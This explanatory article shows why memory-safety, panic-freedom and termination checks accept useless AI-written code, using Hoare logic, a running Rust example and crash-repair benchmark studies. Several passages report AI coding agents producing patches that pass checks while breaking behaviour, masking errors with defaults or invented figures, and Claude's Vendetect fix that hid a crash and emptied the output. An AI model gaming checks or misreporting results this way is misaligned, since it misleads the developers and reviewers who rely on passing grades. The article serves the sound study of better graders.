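# Programs that never crash and do nothing useful: what generic checks miss when grading AI-written code

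## What memory safety, panic-freedom and termination checks test

AI systems write a large and growing share of new software. A *grader* is any automatic procedure that accepts or rejects a program they submit. Developers use graders to score models on coding benchmarks, to reward models during training, and to decide which changes go into a product. The last use matters more than it used to because people now read less of the code. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes how programmers have gone from being authors who checked each suggested line to being supervisors, and often just consumers of the model's output.

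The natural way to grade a program is to compare it with a *specification*, a precise statement of what it should do. The hard part is writing one for every task. *AuXSpec* (2026) treats the expertise and effort this takes as a basic obstacle to verifying code at scale, and *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) argues that the obstacle becomes more important as models get better at code and proofs. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether models can fix real software issues and prove the fixes correct, found that giving the agent a correct specification raised its success rate from 85.0% to between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the proof tool. Some of that gain came from the specification revealing which functions to change, but the success rate was still 6.9 points higher on average than that of an agent given only that hint. Asking the agent to write its own specification first did not help.

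A *generic property* is a requirement that makes no reference to the task, such as "never reads outside its memory", so a grader can apply the same check to a sorting routine and a web server. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Rust time library Hifitime's author, who had little experience of formal verification, wrote 11 short checks that tested only whether operations crash. These checks exposed eight categories of bug that 78 existing tests had missed. Such checks also run quickly. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) reports a median time of 0.62 seconds across 2,005 verification tasks from 24 open-source projects.

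### Specifications and oracles

A specification usually has two halves. The *precondition* says what must hold before the program runs, and the *postcondition* says what the program must make true when it finishes. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) uses the standard notation, in which a program C turns an input x into an output C(x), P is the precondition and Q the postcondition:

for every x, if P(x) holds, then Q(x, C(x)) holds.

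Kolyakov and colleagues give the example of a function `inc` that adds one to a number. Its precondition is that the input is below 100, and its postcondition is that the result equals the input plus one. Few real specifications are this complete. *claimcheck* (2026) describes a sorting routine whose postcondition requires only that the output be in increasing order. It doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input, and a proof that the code meets the postcondition won't reveal this omission. Tests are also specifications, but very partial ones, because each specifies the correct result for a single input.

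In the testing literature, a *test oracle* is any procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour, such as a postcondition, a trusted older program or a person reading the output. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, distinguishes the *implicit oracle*, which relies on general knowledge and needs neither a formal specification nor any understanding of the task. With few exceptions, such as a tool built to provoke crashes, a crash or a hang is wrong whatever the program is for. This is why *fuzzing*, which feeds a program random inputs and waits for it to fail, works when nobody knows the right outputs. An implicit oracle detects some incorrect behaviour but doesn't establish whether the rest is correct.

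### Three properties, with a failing line for each

*Memory safety* means that the program never reads, writes or frees memory it has no right to. Given the C array `int a[10]`, whose positions run from 0 to 9, this line breaks it:

```c
a[10] = 0;
```

The Rust compiler enforces ownership rules that prevent memory errors in ordinary "safe" code. These rules don't guarantee memory safety inside blocks that the programmer marks `unsafe`, for instance to follow a raw pointer. Delmas and colleagues cite a finding that roughly a quarter of published Rust packages contain at least one such block.

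*Panic-freedom* means that the program never aborts through a panic, a failed assertion or an uncaught exception. A panic is Rust's way of giving up in an orderly fashion, and an out-of-bounds index in safe Rust causes one, where the same mistake in C may silently corrupt memory. The following line panics if `line` holds anything other than a number, because `unwrap` takes the value out of a successful result and aborts on a failed one:

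```rust
let n: u64 = line.parse().unwrap();
```

Integer overflow, where a sum grows too big for its type, is an awkward case because the same Rust code can panic in a test build and continue with a wrong number in the release. The Rust reference lists overflow under *Behavior not considered unsafe*, as a programmer's error that must cause a panic when debug assertions are on. Turning debug assertions off also disables the overflow checks.

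*Termination* means that the program finishes on every allowed input. This loop never advances `i`, and so runs forever whenever `i` starts below `n`:

```rust
while i < n { last = i; }
```

### How the tools check them

A *sanitizer* is instrumentation that stops a running program when it commits a memory or arithmetic error. The grader builds the program with the instrumentation, runs it on a set of inputs and rejects it at the first report. Panics show up without instrumentation. For termination, the grader can only set a time limit, which does not distinguish an endless loop from a slow one. These checks can only catch errors that the chosen inputs trigger. Firecracker, the virtual machine monitor behind Amazon's Lambda service, had a bug that let a guest machine make it panic on boot by placing part of a device queue at a particular address, which neither tests nor fuzzing had covered.

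A *verifier* proves a property for all inputs, or for all inputs up to a bound. Kani, the tool that found the Firecracker bug, is of the bounded kind. It works on Rust and uses CBMC, an older bounded model checker for C, as its engine. Such a tool translates the program into a logical formula and joins to it the negation of the property:

E(τ) ∧ ¬P(τ)

Here τ is an execution, E(τ) is true if the program can run that way within the bound, and P(τ) is true if the run respects the property. A solver looks for a τ that makes the whole formula true. If it finds one, that τ is a concrete failing run; if none exists, the property holds for every run the formula covers. The developer supplies a *harness*, a few lines of code that create arbitrary inputs, restrict them if necessary and call the function.

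Loops are difficult to check because a formula has a fixed size. The tool copies the loop body a set number of times and then inserts an *unwinding assertion* that the loop has ended. CBMC's *Loop unwinding* page illustrates this with two programs. One fills an array of ten cells and passes. The other fills an array of arbitrary length. With a bound of ten iterations, its ordinary assertions also pass, but the unwinding assertion fails, which shows that the tool left out some runs. Bounded checkers use these assertions to test termination. If they all pass, every loop ends within the bound, but if one fails, the loop may be endless or just longer than the bound. By default, however, CBMC replaces the bare loop `while(1){}` with an assumption of false, which discards every run that reaches it, so this hang can go unreported.

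Deductive verifiers rely on annotations instead of a bound. Loops are usually annotated with an *invariant*, a fact that stays true on every pass, and a *measure*, a non-negative whole number that shrinks on every pass, so the loop must end. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, proves that a program has no run-time errors. It also proves termination, except in loops that the programmer exempts. Creusot checks Rust code for panics, overflows and failed assertions, but needs further annotations to show that the code does the right thing.

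Kani also accepts loop annotations, and Delmas and colleagues demonstrate their benefit with Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. On 64-bit numbers the loop runs at most 93 times, yet the bounded check had not finished after an hour. With an invariant and a measure, checking the annotated function took 0.54 seconds. Somebody has to find the invariant, though, so even checking a generic property can require some thought about the particular program. Without a measure, Kani warns that it has not ruled out an endless loop in the annotated code.

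### What CBMC and Kani check by default

Kolyakov and colleagues count 17 built-in properties in CBMC version 6 and 11 in Kani. By their count, each tool enables eight of them by default. The table draws on Debian's *cbmc* manual page and Kani's *Soundness* page.

| Fault | CBMC | Kani |
|---|---|---|
| Use of an invalid pointer | on | on |
| Array index out of bounds | on | on |
| Division by zero | on | on |
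| Shift by too many bits | on | on |
| Signed integer overflow | on | on |
| Unsigned integer overflow | off | on |
| Conversion of infinity or "not a number" to an integer | off | on |
| Memory that the program never frees | off | on |
| Failed assertion (in Rust, any panic) | on | on |
| Loop that outruns the bound | on | on |

CBMC and Kani group the checks differently, so the rows do not match the count of eight. By default, CBMC also treats every memory allocation as one that may fail, which catches C programs that use the result without checking it. The sources disagree about memory leaks. Kani's documentation includes them in the default checks, but the list of automatic checks in the paper by Delmas and colleagues does not. Kani does not check for data races because it handles only sequential code.

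CBMC's default overflow check can catch errors even in code meant to prevent overflow. CBMC's *Property checking* page shows a C program that tests whether `x + y <= INT_MAX` before it adds `x` and `y`, and CBMC reports an overflow in the test itself.

Projects also tend to check what their tool checks by default. Among the projects that Kolyakov and colleagues studied, those using CBMC had 96.9% of default properties on and 52.8% of optional ones, while those using Kani had 100% and 0%. No project had switched a default off, though most add their own assertions. CBMC had no standard set of default checks before version 6.0, and the FreeRTOS projects, which still use 5.95.1, lack some of the newer checks. A grader that runs CBMC with default settings may therefore check less than its builder expects.

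### A running example

For example, the Rust function `total(text)` reads one non-negative whole number from each line of a text and returns their sum, or an error if a line is malformed or the sum overflows. A line is malformed if Rust's parser for 64-bit unsigned integers rejects it. The precondition excludes no input, so a text with a malformed line is valid, and the function should return an error for it. Here is a correct version.

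```rust
fn total(text: &str) -> Result<u64, &'static str> {
    let mut sum: u64 = 0;
    for line in text.lines() {
        let n = line.parse::<u64>().map_err(|_| "malformed line")?;
        sum = sum.checked_add(n).ok_or("sum too large")?;
    }
    Ok(sum)
}
```

`Ok(sum)` is how a Rust function reports success with a value, and each question mark hands an error straight back to the caller. The *panicking version* replaces the two lines inside the loop with these:

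```rust
let n = line.parse::<u64>().unwrap();
sum += n;
```

It panics on a malformed line. On overflow, it either panics or continues with a wrong sum, depending on the build. Its result is correct when the text is well-formed and the sum doesn't overflow.

The *error-swallowing version* is the correct one with a single line changed, so that a malformed line counts as 0:

```rust
let n = line.parse::<u64>().unwrap_or(0);
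```

A *swallowed error* is a failure that the code detects and then hides from its caller, which is exactly what `unwrap_or(0)` does here. Last comes a *stub*, a deliberately trivial program that somebody submits to test a grader:

```rust
fn total(_text: &str) -> Result<u64, &'static str> { Ok(0) }
```

The first three result columns below give the properties of the programs themselves, and the last two give their answers on two short texts.

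| Version | Memory safety | Panic-freedom | Termination | Lines `2`, `3` | Lines `2`, `x`, `3` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | passes | passes | passes | `Ok(5)` | error |
| Panicking | passes | fails | passes | `Ok(5)` | panic |
| Error-swallowing | passes | passes | passes | `Ok(5)` | `Ok(5)` |
| Stub | passes | passes | passes | `Ok(0)` | `Ok(0)` |

All four versions pass the memory safety check in the first column because they are written in safe Rust. They also pass the termination check, because the loops run once per line of a finite text and a panic counts as finishing. Panics are already penalised under panic-freedom.

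Whether a grader would reproduce the table depends on the inputs it tries. A test run that tried only well-formed texts with small sums would pass the panicking version. A Kani harness that tried every text of up to ten characters would catch the `unwrap` but not the unguarded addition, because the shortest text whose sum overflows has 22 characters (a twenty-digit number, a line break and a 1). Neither the test run nor the harness would reject the other two faulty versions, however many inputs it tried. The stub passes every check in the table but is right only when the true total is zero. A *useless program* is one that, like the stub, passes the generic checks but fails its task on many or all valid inputs.

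## Why a program that does nothing passes every generic check

The stub version of `total` passes the checks for memory safety, panic-freedom and termination because none of them constrains the result. A short logical argument makes this precise and shows that adding more generic properties would not solve the problem.

### The triple [P] C [true]

In 1969, Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation that ties a program to its precondition and postcondition. His version describes the results only "provided that the program successfully terminates". Pulte, in *Hoare logic*, a set of lecture slides, uses square brackets for the stronger claim known as *total correctness*:

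[P] C [Q]

This triple holds if, whenever the program C starts in a state that satisfies P, it finishes, and the final state satisfies Q.

No command can fault in Pulte's small teaching language, but a run in C or Rust can also end in a memory error or a panic, so "finishes" has to mean "finishes normally". Verifiers already work this way. VeriFast, which Vogels, Jacobs and Piessens describe, reports illegal memory accesses as well as violations of the user's own contracts.

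Read like this, the three generic checks add up to a triple. Termination means that every run ends, and memory safety and panic-freedom mean that it ends normally. No check restricts the final state, so the postcondition is `true`, the condition that every state satisfies:

[P] C [true]

Now let C be `skip`, the textbook command that does nothing. The proof takes two steps:

1. `skip` finishes at once and changes nothing, so whatever held before it holds after it. In particular, [true] skip [true].
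2. Every state that satisfies P also satisfies `true`, so [P] skip [true].

A Rust function must return a value of its declared type, so it can't do nothing at all. It can come closest by returning a constant such as `Ok(0)`, and the same proof covers that case.

The proof works for every P, including one that allows any input. Useful programs often need a stricter P. Pulte gives the example of a loop that subtracts 1 from X until X reaches 0. The loop terminates only if X starts at 0 or above. A grader that didn't exclude negative numbers would reject this loop and accept `skip`.

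### The same verdict for every task

The argument extends to any grader that uses no information about the task. Take all the tasks with a given input type and output type. Each consists of a precondition P and a postcondition Q. A generic grader may need P, for instance to restrict the inputs in a Kani harness, but it never uses Q. Its verdict on a program C is therefore a function of C and P alone:

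verdict = G(C, P)

A grader that doesn't use the postcondition gives program C the same verdict on any two tasks with the same precondition P. If it doesn't use P either and accepts C for one task, it accepts C for every task with the same types.

The correct version of `total`, for example, has the same types as `largest`, a function that returns the largest number in a text. A generic grader that accepts this code as `total` also accepts it as `largest`, although the code returns 5 for the lines `2` and `3`, and `largest` should return 3.

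If the output type has at least two values, every program C that the grader accepts is completely wrong for some task. Let Q require that the result differ from C(x). Another program can meet this requirement because there is always another value to return. C fails it on every valid input, but the grader still accepts C.

A stricter generic grader could catch some stubs, for example by rejecting any function that ignores its argument. That would catch `Ok(0)`, but not `total` submitted as `largest`. A grader needs some information about Q to separate right answers from wrong ones.

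### Safety, liveness and deleted code

Removing code from a working program also rarely sets off a generic check. The distinction between *safety* and *liveness* properties, which Lamport (1977) named in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, helps explain why. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made these definitions precise. They treat an execution σ as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that has finished repeats its last state forever. Write σᵢ for the first i states of σ. A property S is a safety property if every violation becomes final at some identifiable point:

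if σ violates S, then for some i, every continuation of σᵢ violates S.

A property L is a liveness property if no finite beginning rules it out:

for every finite beginning α, some continuation of α satisfies L.

Memory safety and panic-freedom are safety properties, which a program violates only by taking a bad step, such as reading outside its memory. If an early return cuts a run short, every step of the shorter run was already in the longer one. The early return therefore can't introduce an out-of-bounds read, though it may remove one.

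*Partial correctness*, which requires that a program never finish with a wrong result, is also a safety property, but a generic grader does not check it. The bad event here is stopping in the wrong state, so an early return can itself be the violation.

Measurements of AI-written repairs fit this account. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 AI agents 213 faults to repair in C and C++ projects, then ran the repaired programs on inputs that don't trigger the fault. On average, 95.7% of the repairs caused no new sanitizer error, but only 75.5% produced the same output as a trusted repair. Damage to a program's behaviour therefore often leaves its memory safety intact, although the figures don't isolate deletion because the agents made many kinds of edits.

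Sarker and Lahiri (2026), in *DeepDiff*, ran 251 wrong repairs on benign inputs. All of these repairs had stopped the reported crash. Checking only for new crashes and failed builds exposed 6% of them. Comparing behaviour with the original program exposed 64%, but also flagged 18% of the correct repairs. *CodeMechanic* (2026) reports the same trade-off in tool-generated guards against memory errors. Some of the guards prevent memory corruption but trigger too often, blocking valid uses of the program.

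### When deletion does cause a fault

An early return can skip work that earlier code made necessary. For example, if a program returns after allocating memory but before freeing it, the memory leaks. CBMC's default settings would miss this leak.

A lock, which gives one thread at a time exclusive use of shared data, creates a similar duty. In an example from Pulte's slides, one thread adds 1 to a shared number twice and another adds 2, each holding the lock while it works. The number must be even whenever the lock is free. If the first thread returned after its first addition, it would leave the number odd and the lock still held. The second thread could then wait forever for the lock and never terminate. A return on the first line avoids these problems because the function has not yet allocated or locked anything.

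Deleting a line from the middle of a program is riskier than stopping early, because the rest of the program still runs, possibly in a state it was not written for. Removing a bounds check, an initialisation or a return can cause a fault. Sarker and Lahiri describe a bug in OpenSC, a smart-card library, where a function frees a record and then calls a macro that returns from the function only if an error code is negative. When the error code is zero, the function continues and reads the freed record.

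A stub can also cause a fault in its caller. If the stub for `total` returns zero and the caller divides by that result, the division panics. Checking `total` alone would miss this, but checking the whole program could find it.

### What the termination check adds

Without a termination check, the easiest program to submit would be an endless loop. Tarlecki's *Semantics & Verification* starts with a short program that computes the whole-number part of a square root, then offers `while true do skip` as "another correct solution". It is correct under partial correctness, which requires only that a program give the right answer if it finishes. The loop never finishes, so it can't violate any postcondition, and a grader that checks only partial correctness would pass it even against a complete specification.

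Requiring termination rejects a program that loops forever, but a program that returns immediately still passes. Termination is a liveness property, meaning that it requires some good event to happen eventually. Alpern and Schneider describe that event as completion of the final instruction, which a program can reach without doing anything useful.

Alpern and Schneider list a more demanding liveness property, *guaranteed service*, which requires a program to eventually satisfy every request. This suits a web server better than termination does, because a web server isn't supposed to terminate. But a grader can't check it without knowing what satisfies a request, which depends on the task.

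### A panic scores below a wrong sum

If each version of `total` gets one point for every generic check it passes, the panicking version scores two, while the error-swallowing version and the stub each score three. Yet the panicking version, unlike the stub, adds up ordinary texts correctly.

Two small edits would raise the panicking version to three points:

```rust
let n = line.parse::<u64>().unwrap_or(0);
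sum = sum.wrapping_add(n);
```

`wrapping_add` discards whatever doesn't fit instead of panicking. The edited program gives the right answer on the same texts as before, but it now returns a wrong sum on a malformed line, where it used to panic, and always returns a wrong sum on overflow. A caller who receives `Ok(5)` can't tell whether the text held `2` and `3` or `2`, `x` and `3`. Training against this grader would reward a model for making its failures harder to see.

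Shen and colleagues found a similar reversal between AI models. One check, even narrower than the three generic ones, tested only whether the input that caused the original crash still caused it. GPT-5 passed this check on 96.2% of tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 77.9%, both in the same agent software. When the researchers also tested related crashing inputs and normal behaviour, GPT-5 solved 42.3% of tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash 44.1%.

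A wrong answer can do less harm than a panic. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025 after a settings file for its bot detector grew past a fixed limit (Cloudflare, 2025). It was running two versions of its proxy, the software that routes this traffic. The new version, written in Rust, called `unwrap()` on the resulting error and panicked, so visitors got error pages. The old version reported no error and gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked bots by score would have turned away many real visitors, but those who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. During the outage, engineers moved two services back to the old proxy because it did less harm.

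In that case, panic-freedom would have ranked the two versions correctly. With `total`, the panic is probably the better failure if the sum goes on an invoice. The choice depends on how the result will be used, and Cloudflare says in a follow-up on its repairs that it decides case by case. Its systems now fall back on the last settings that worked, and where none exist, the teams have decided for each product whether reduced service is better than none.

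### What a failed check proves

Since every state satisfies `true`, any program that meets a full specification also passes the generic checks:

if [P] C [Q] holds, then [P] C [true] holds.

A program that fails [P] C [true] therefore fails every specification with that precondition. If P describes the valid inputs correctly, a grader can reject the program without needing the postcondition Q. If a verifier proves the triple, the result also holds for untested inputs.

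Generic checks can catch a fault that a proof of the right answer misses. Hoare's paper contains a formal proof about a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The proof shows that if the program finishes, the quotient and remainder satisfy the expected equation and the remainder is less than y. It places no restriction on y, so y can be zero, in which case each pass subtracts nothing and the loop never ends. Hoare points out that his rules give no basis for proving termination, but a termination check would find this fault.

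Similar faults survive for years in production code. A second outage, on 5 December 2025, affected customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic and lasted about 25 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) traced it to a line of Lua, a scripting language, that tried to read a field of a nonexistent object. The error had gone undetected for many years. The company notes that languages with strong type systems prevent errors of this kind, and the Rust replacement for that code did not have the error.

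Cloudflare has since banned `.unwrap()` outside tests and build scripts, and AI reviewers flag violations across its codebase. The company says its new rules would have stopped both outages before the code was merged. The ban would also block the version of `total` that panics, but it would not by itself block `unwrap_or(0)`.

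## The forms that useless code takes

Useless programs differ in when they go wrong. Some give a wrong answer on almost every valid input, so one ordinary test can expose them. Others work until they meet a problem such as a malformed line, a missing record or a service that doesn't respond. A grader has to create the problem to see the fault.

The table lists seven common patterns, each as a small change to the correct version of `total`. The correct version returns `Ok(5)` for the lines `2` and `3`, and an error for the lines `2`, `x` and `3`.

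| Pattern | Lines `2`, `3` | Lines `2`, `x`, `3` |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Constant return or empty body | `Ok(0)` | `Ok(0)` |
| 2. Early return before the work | `Ok(0)` | `Ok(0)` |
| 3. Deletion of an operation that could fail | `Ok(0)` | error |
| 4. Condition that rejects valid input | error | error |
| 5. Caught error, then normal continuation | `Ok(5)` | `Ok(5)` |
| 6. Default or invented value | `Ok(5)` | `Ok(5)` |
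| 7. Success returned after a failure | `Ok(5)` | `Ok(2)` |

Like the earlier versions of `total`, all seven pass the checks for memory safety and termination. They also pass the check for panic-freedom, because none of them unwraps a failed result or adds without an overflow check.

A grader needs both texts to reject all seven patterns. Patterns 5 to 7 pass on the ordinary text, and patterns 3 and 4 pass on the malformed text because an error is the right answer to it.

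### Code that is wrong on nearly every input

The stub that returns `Ok(0)` is a constant return. For a function that changes its argument instead of returning a value, the equivalent is an empty body:

```rust
fn sort(_items: &mut [u64]) {}
```

This function is correct for any list that is already in order but fails on the list `2`, `1`. Empty code can also survive for a long time in production, even in the program that does the checking. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in a live system of AI agents, describes an audit program that read the code for its checks from one field of a settings file. For 67 checks, the code was in a field with a different name, so for months the audit ran an empty program in place of each one and recorded a pass. The mistake was discovered only when somebody added a new check, deliberately broke the system to make sure that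 the check would fail, and saw it pass.

An early return skips the work for some inputs. At the top of `total`, the following line returns 0 for every text that contains a line break:

```rust
if text.contains('\n') { return Ok(0); }
```

A model might add such a line to stop a crash it has seen only on longer texts. The loop below the line is still correct, and the program still gives the right answer for a text that holds only `7`. The fault appears when the text holds the lines `2` and `3`.

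Deletion removes the operation that could go wrong. The addition in `total` can overflow, so a model could avoid the overflow by dropping that line from the loop:

```rust
for line in text.lines() {
    let n = line.parse::<u64>().map_err(|_| "malformed line")?;
}
```

This looks much more like a working program than the stub does. It reads every line and returns an error for a malformed one, so it would get past a grader that rejects functions which ignore their argument. But the sum stays at 0, even when the input lines are `2` and `3`. The Rust compiler warns about the unused variable `n` but still compiles the program. Researchers in automatic program repair call a patch *plausible* if it passes all the tests in the validation suite, but such a patch can still remove functionality that people want, as *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out.

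A condition can also be so broad that it rejects valid input. This one, again at the top of `total`, looks like a sensible way to keep out letters and minus signs:

```rust
if !text.chars().all(|c| c.is_ascii_digit()) {
    return Err("malformed line");
}
```

A line break isn't a digit either, so the function now rejects every text with more than one line.

How often such a program is wrong depends on how much valid input the condition covers. *ContraFix* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes an AI system that repairs security faults, reports a narrower case in the image library OpenJPEG. One of the formats the library reads starts with a header that gives the image's width, height and maximum pixel value. A valid file may put these on one line or spread them over several. To block a malicious file, the system added a check that all three values were on the current line. This stopped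 the attack, but it also rejected valid files with headers spread over several lines. Files with one-line headers still opened, so a test with an ordinary image could easily have missed the fault. Liu and colleagues recommend testing repairs on valid inputs near the boundary as well as on malicious ones.

### The Vendetect repair

A repair can leave plenty of code in place and still empty the program's output. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a case involving the company's own tool, Vendetect. It compares two Git repositories, which hold a project's files and their history, and finds code that one has copied from the other. A developer who suspected that a new open-source tool contained stolen code ran Vendetect to check, but it crashed and printed a *stack trace*, a list of the function calls active at the time.

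The developer asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for help. Claude blamed a complicated recursive function (one that calls itself) that was central to the analysis. This was a reasonable suspicion, because deep recursion can crash a Python program. Claude filed a detailed bug report and submitted an extensive change that replaced the recursion with a loop.

Vendetect's author, who had written the function months earlier, reviewed the change and at first found the explanation plausible. The change made the stack trace disappear, but Vendetect's output was now empty and its unit tests failed.

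The diagnosis was also wrong. The function's inputs never made it call itself more than a few times. The author later reproduced the crash with the original code and traced it to two files in the developer's repository whose names differed only in capitalisation. By default, macOS treats such names as identical, so Git raised an error. Vendetect had printed that error correctly and then buried it under a stack trace. The rewritten function presumably never reached the Git operation that failed, which would explain why the crash went away. The author's fix handled the name clash and printed a clearer message.

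A grader that checked only for the crash would have accepted Claude's change. The empty output could also have misled the developer, because an empty result from a tool that looks for copied code suggests that nobody copied anything. The project's existing unit tests failed on the change, so running them was enough to catch the fault without a new specification.

### Code that is wrong only when something fails

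In Python, a program can catch an exception and do nothing about it by writing `except Exception: pass`. Rust reports most failures through return values instead, but a program can ignore those too:

```rust
if let Ok(n) = line.parse::<u64>() {
    sum = sum.checked_add(n).ok_or("sum too large")?;
}
```

This version of the loop body skips malformed lines. It gives the right sum for every well-formed text, so only a text with a malformed line exposes it.

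In larger programs, the failure often comes from outside the program, and no ordinary input will trigger it. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five AI coding tools and recorded what went wrong. One, a journal app, had a button that generated a summary of the user's entry. When the request failed, the app caught the error and wrote it to the developer console, a log that most users never open. The screen kept showing "Generating…". To the user this looked like an endless loop, but the code that handled the click had finished, so a termination check would pass. To catch the bug, a grader would have to make the summary request fail and then look at the screen.

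A default value hides a failure in a different way, by supplying something for the program to work with. The `unwrap_or(0)` in the error-swallowing version of `total` does this, and so does the following line of Python, which adds up a shopping bill:

```python
bill = sum(prices.get(item, 0) for item in basket)
```

Here `get` returns the item's price, or 0 if the price list doesn't contain the item. If a basket contains an unlisted item, the customer gets that item free. The more direct `prices[item]` would raise an exception, which a check for panic-freedom would penalise. Repairs of memory faults can have the same weakness. *CodeMechanic* has a separate category for patches that prevent the bad memory access but may silently process malformed input wrongly.

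If the failure is permanent, a default makes the program wrong on every input. Suppose item names are in capitals in the price list but not in the basket. Every lookup then fails, and every bill is 0. DAPLab found a similar fault in a journal app. The coding agent had used a placeholder instead of asking for a real access key, so the request for a summary failed and the user got a fixed text that began "Today was a good day". An ordinary test with an entry about a bad day would have caught this.

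Invented values are harder to notice than zeros. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 records of three AI models working with files and databases. Some questions asked for the figures of a company that wasn't in the database, and the expected answer was 0. DeepSeek V3.1 sometimes established that the company was missing and then used the figures of a company with a similar name. In other runs it left out the company filter and calculated the answer for all companies. Both mistakes produce a believable number. Granite 4 Small made a more visible mistake on a revenue question. In four of its 11 failed runs, it wrongly concluded that a table it needed was missing. In the example Roig prints, it answered `null` and explained why, which is also wrong but is unlikely to be mistaken for a revenue figure.

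The remaining pattern abandons the work and returns a success anyway. In `total`, it takes one changed line:

```rust
let Ok(n) = line.parse::<u64>() else { break };
```

The loop stops at the first malformed line, and the function returns the sum so far. For the lines `2`, `x` and `3`, the caller receives `Ok(2)`. A function that saves a file can contain the same mistake, which a full disk would expose. The damage can be greater there, because a caller that receives a success may then delete the only other copy.

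The audit program in *When Errors Become Narratives* could print that all invariants held even when some of its checks had crashed. Its summary counted only checks with the status "fail", but a crashed check got the status "error".

Web services can fail this way too. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) defines a silent failure as a response that has a success status but doesn't answer the request, for example because the service ignored a filter. A caller that checks only the status can't detect the failure.

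*SilentProbe* (2026) looked at what AI agents do after such a response. Of 192 complete runs, 94 ended with a response with no rows of data. The agents tried another search value in only 11 of the 94, and none of these attempts found any data. Some agents tried "information security", "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the term the service accepted was "it". Most of the final answers were suitably cautious, but 41% of the silent failures, in which an empty result looked like a success, led to a false negative, 28% to one without any hedging, and 12% to a made-up figure.

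### When the same code is right

Each of these patterns also has legitimate uses, where the code can be identical to the useless version. Returning `Ok(0)` early from `total` is correct when the text is empty, because the sum of no numbers is zero. Returning an error is correct for a malformed line, because the description of `total` requires one.

Refusing invalid input is often the best repair for a crash. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) counts a repair as fixing the root cause if the program rejects the input where it first reads it, before other code relies on it. A guard placed just before the line that crashes is weaker, because the invalid data stays in the program and may cause trouble elsewhere. A grader that relies on old tests can reject good repairs for being too strict. Liu and colleagues found ten repairs that were consistent with the developers' own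 fixes but failed because old tests still required the faulty behaviour, such as silently accepting malformed input.

A fallback is legitimate if the specification asks for it. *QUIETT* (2026), a system that reorganises tables so that AI models can reason about them more reliably, has a model write some of the code, with instructions to keep the original value whenever parsing fails. The system then checks that the code has created every required column, that no column is completely empty, and that the number of rows hasn't changed without permission. If a check fails, it asks the model again, up to two more times. These checks limit misuse of the fallback, but they would still pass a column in which parsing had failed on every row, because the original values would fill it. Counting how often the code used the fallback would reveal this.

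Optional values are the most common case. Compare the shopping bill with a line that adds up the customer's discounts:

```python
saving = sum(discounts.get(item, 0) for item in basket)
```

Apart from the names, the code is the same. But most items have no discount, and a missing discount means 0, whereas a missing price doesn't mean the item is free. Similarly, a program can reasonably ignore a failure in something it doesn't need, such as a decorative image on a web page.

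You can't always tell from the code alone whether a default is right, so it helps to state the rule in the task. Roig compared two versions of the database questions, one with an added instruction to inspect the database's structure first and to answer 0 if the company was missing. With the added instruction, DeepSeek V3.1's average score rose from 52.9% to 87.5%, and its confusion about missing companies almost disappeared. Part of the gain probably came from inspecting the structure, since the model also stopped guessing what the structure was.

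The same holds for `total`. If its description had asked for the sum of all lines that hold a number, the version that skips malformed lines would be correct, and the original would reject valid input.

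## Crash repair: patches that stop the crash and break the program

A crash found by fuzzing a C or C++ program gives a researcher almost everything needed to test an AI system on the bug, including the crashing input and a sanitizer report with the line where the program failed. The developers' fix, once published, shows how the program should have behaved. Few other kinds of AI-written code come with a trusted version to compare against, so crash repair offers the best measurements of how often code passes a generic check and still does the wrong thing.

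The usual grade uses little of this material. The agent submits a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, which passes if the program no longer crashes when the grader reruns the crashing input. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, call this the most common grade in automatic repair. Some graders also run the project's existing tests or fuzz the patched program, but *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* points out that a patch can pass all of these checks even though the program can still reach the fault another way. Le and colleagues also warn that if bad patches pass and are then used to train a model, the model learns to write more bad patches.

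### How PatchBench built its tasks

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench because agents were scoring suspiciously well under the usual grading. On SEC-bench, an earlier collection of 300 C and C++ faults, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped 97.3% of the crashes. Some of that success probably came from memory, since about a quarter of the patches from three leading agents were very close to the developers' published fix.

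Codex also tended to patch the functions listed in the crash report. A sanitizer report includes the *crash stack*, the list of function calls in progress when the program failed. In 92 of the 300 tasks, the developers had fixed the fault outside the functions on this stack, yet 64% of Codex's patches for these tasks changed a function on the stack and still stopped the crash.

PatchBench uses only faults of this harder kind. The researchers took them from ARVO, a public collection of reproducible faults, and required the developers' fix to lie outside the crash stack. They also compared two sets of functions: F_c, those on the stack at the crash, and F_p, those on the stack when the run first reached the code that the developers later fixed. The overlap between the two had to be at most a half:

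|F_p ∩ F_c| / |F_p ∪ F_c| ≤ 1/2

A low overlap means that the cause is far from the symptom, so an agent can't find it by reading the crash report alone.

To make memorised patches useless, the researchers moved each fault into a newer version of its project. They reversed the developers' patch to get a change that introduces the fault, then searched for the newest version where that change still worked. Next, they renamed variables, rewrote loops and swapped blocks of code around the fault. The share of near-copies of the developers' patches fell to between 0% and 1.4% for the three agents they checked.

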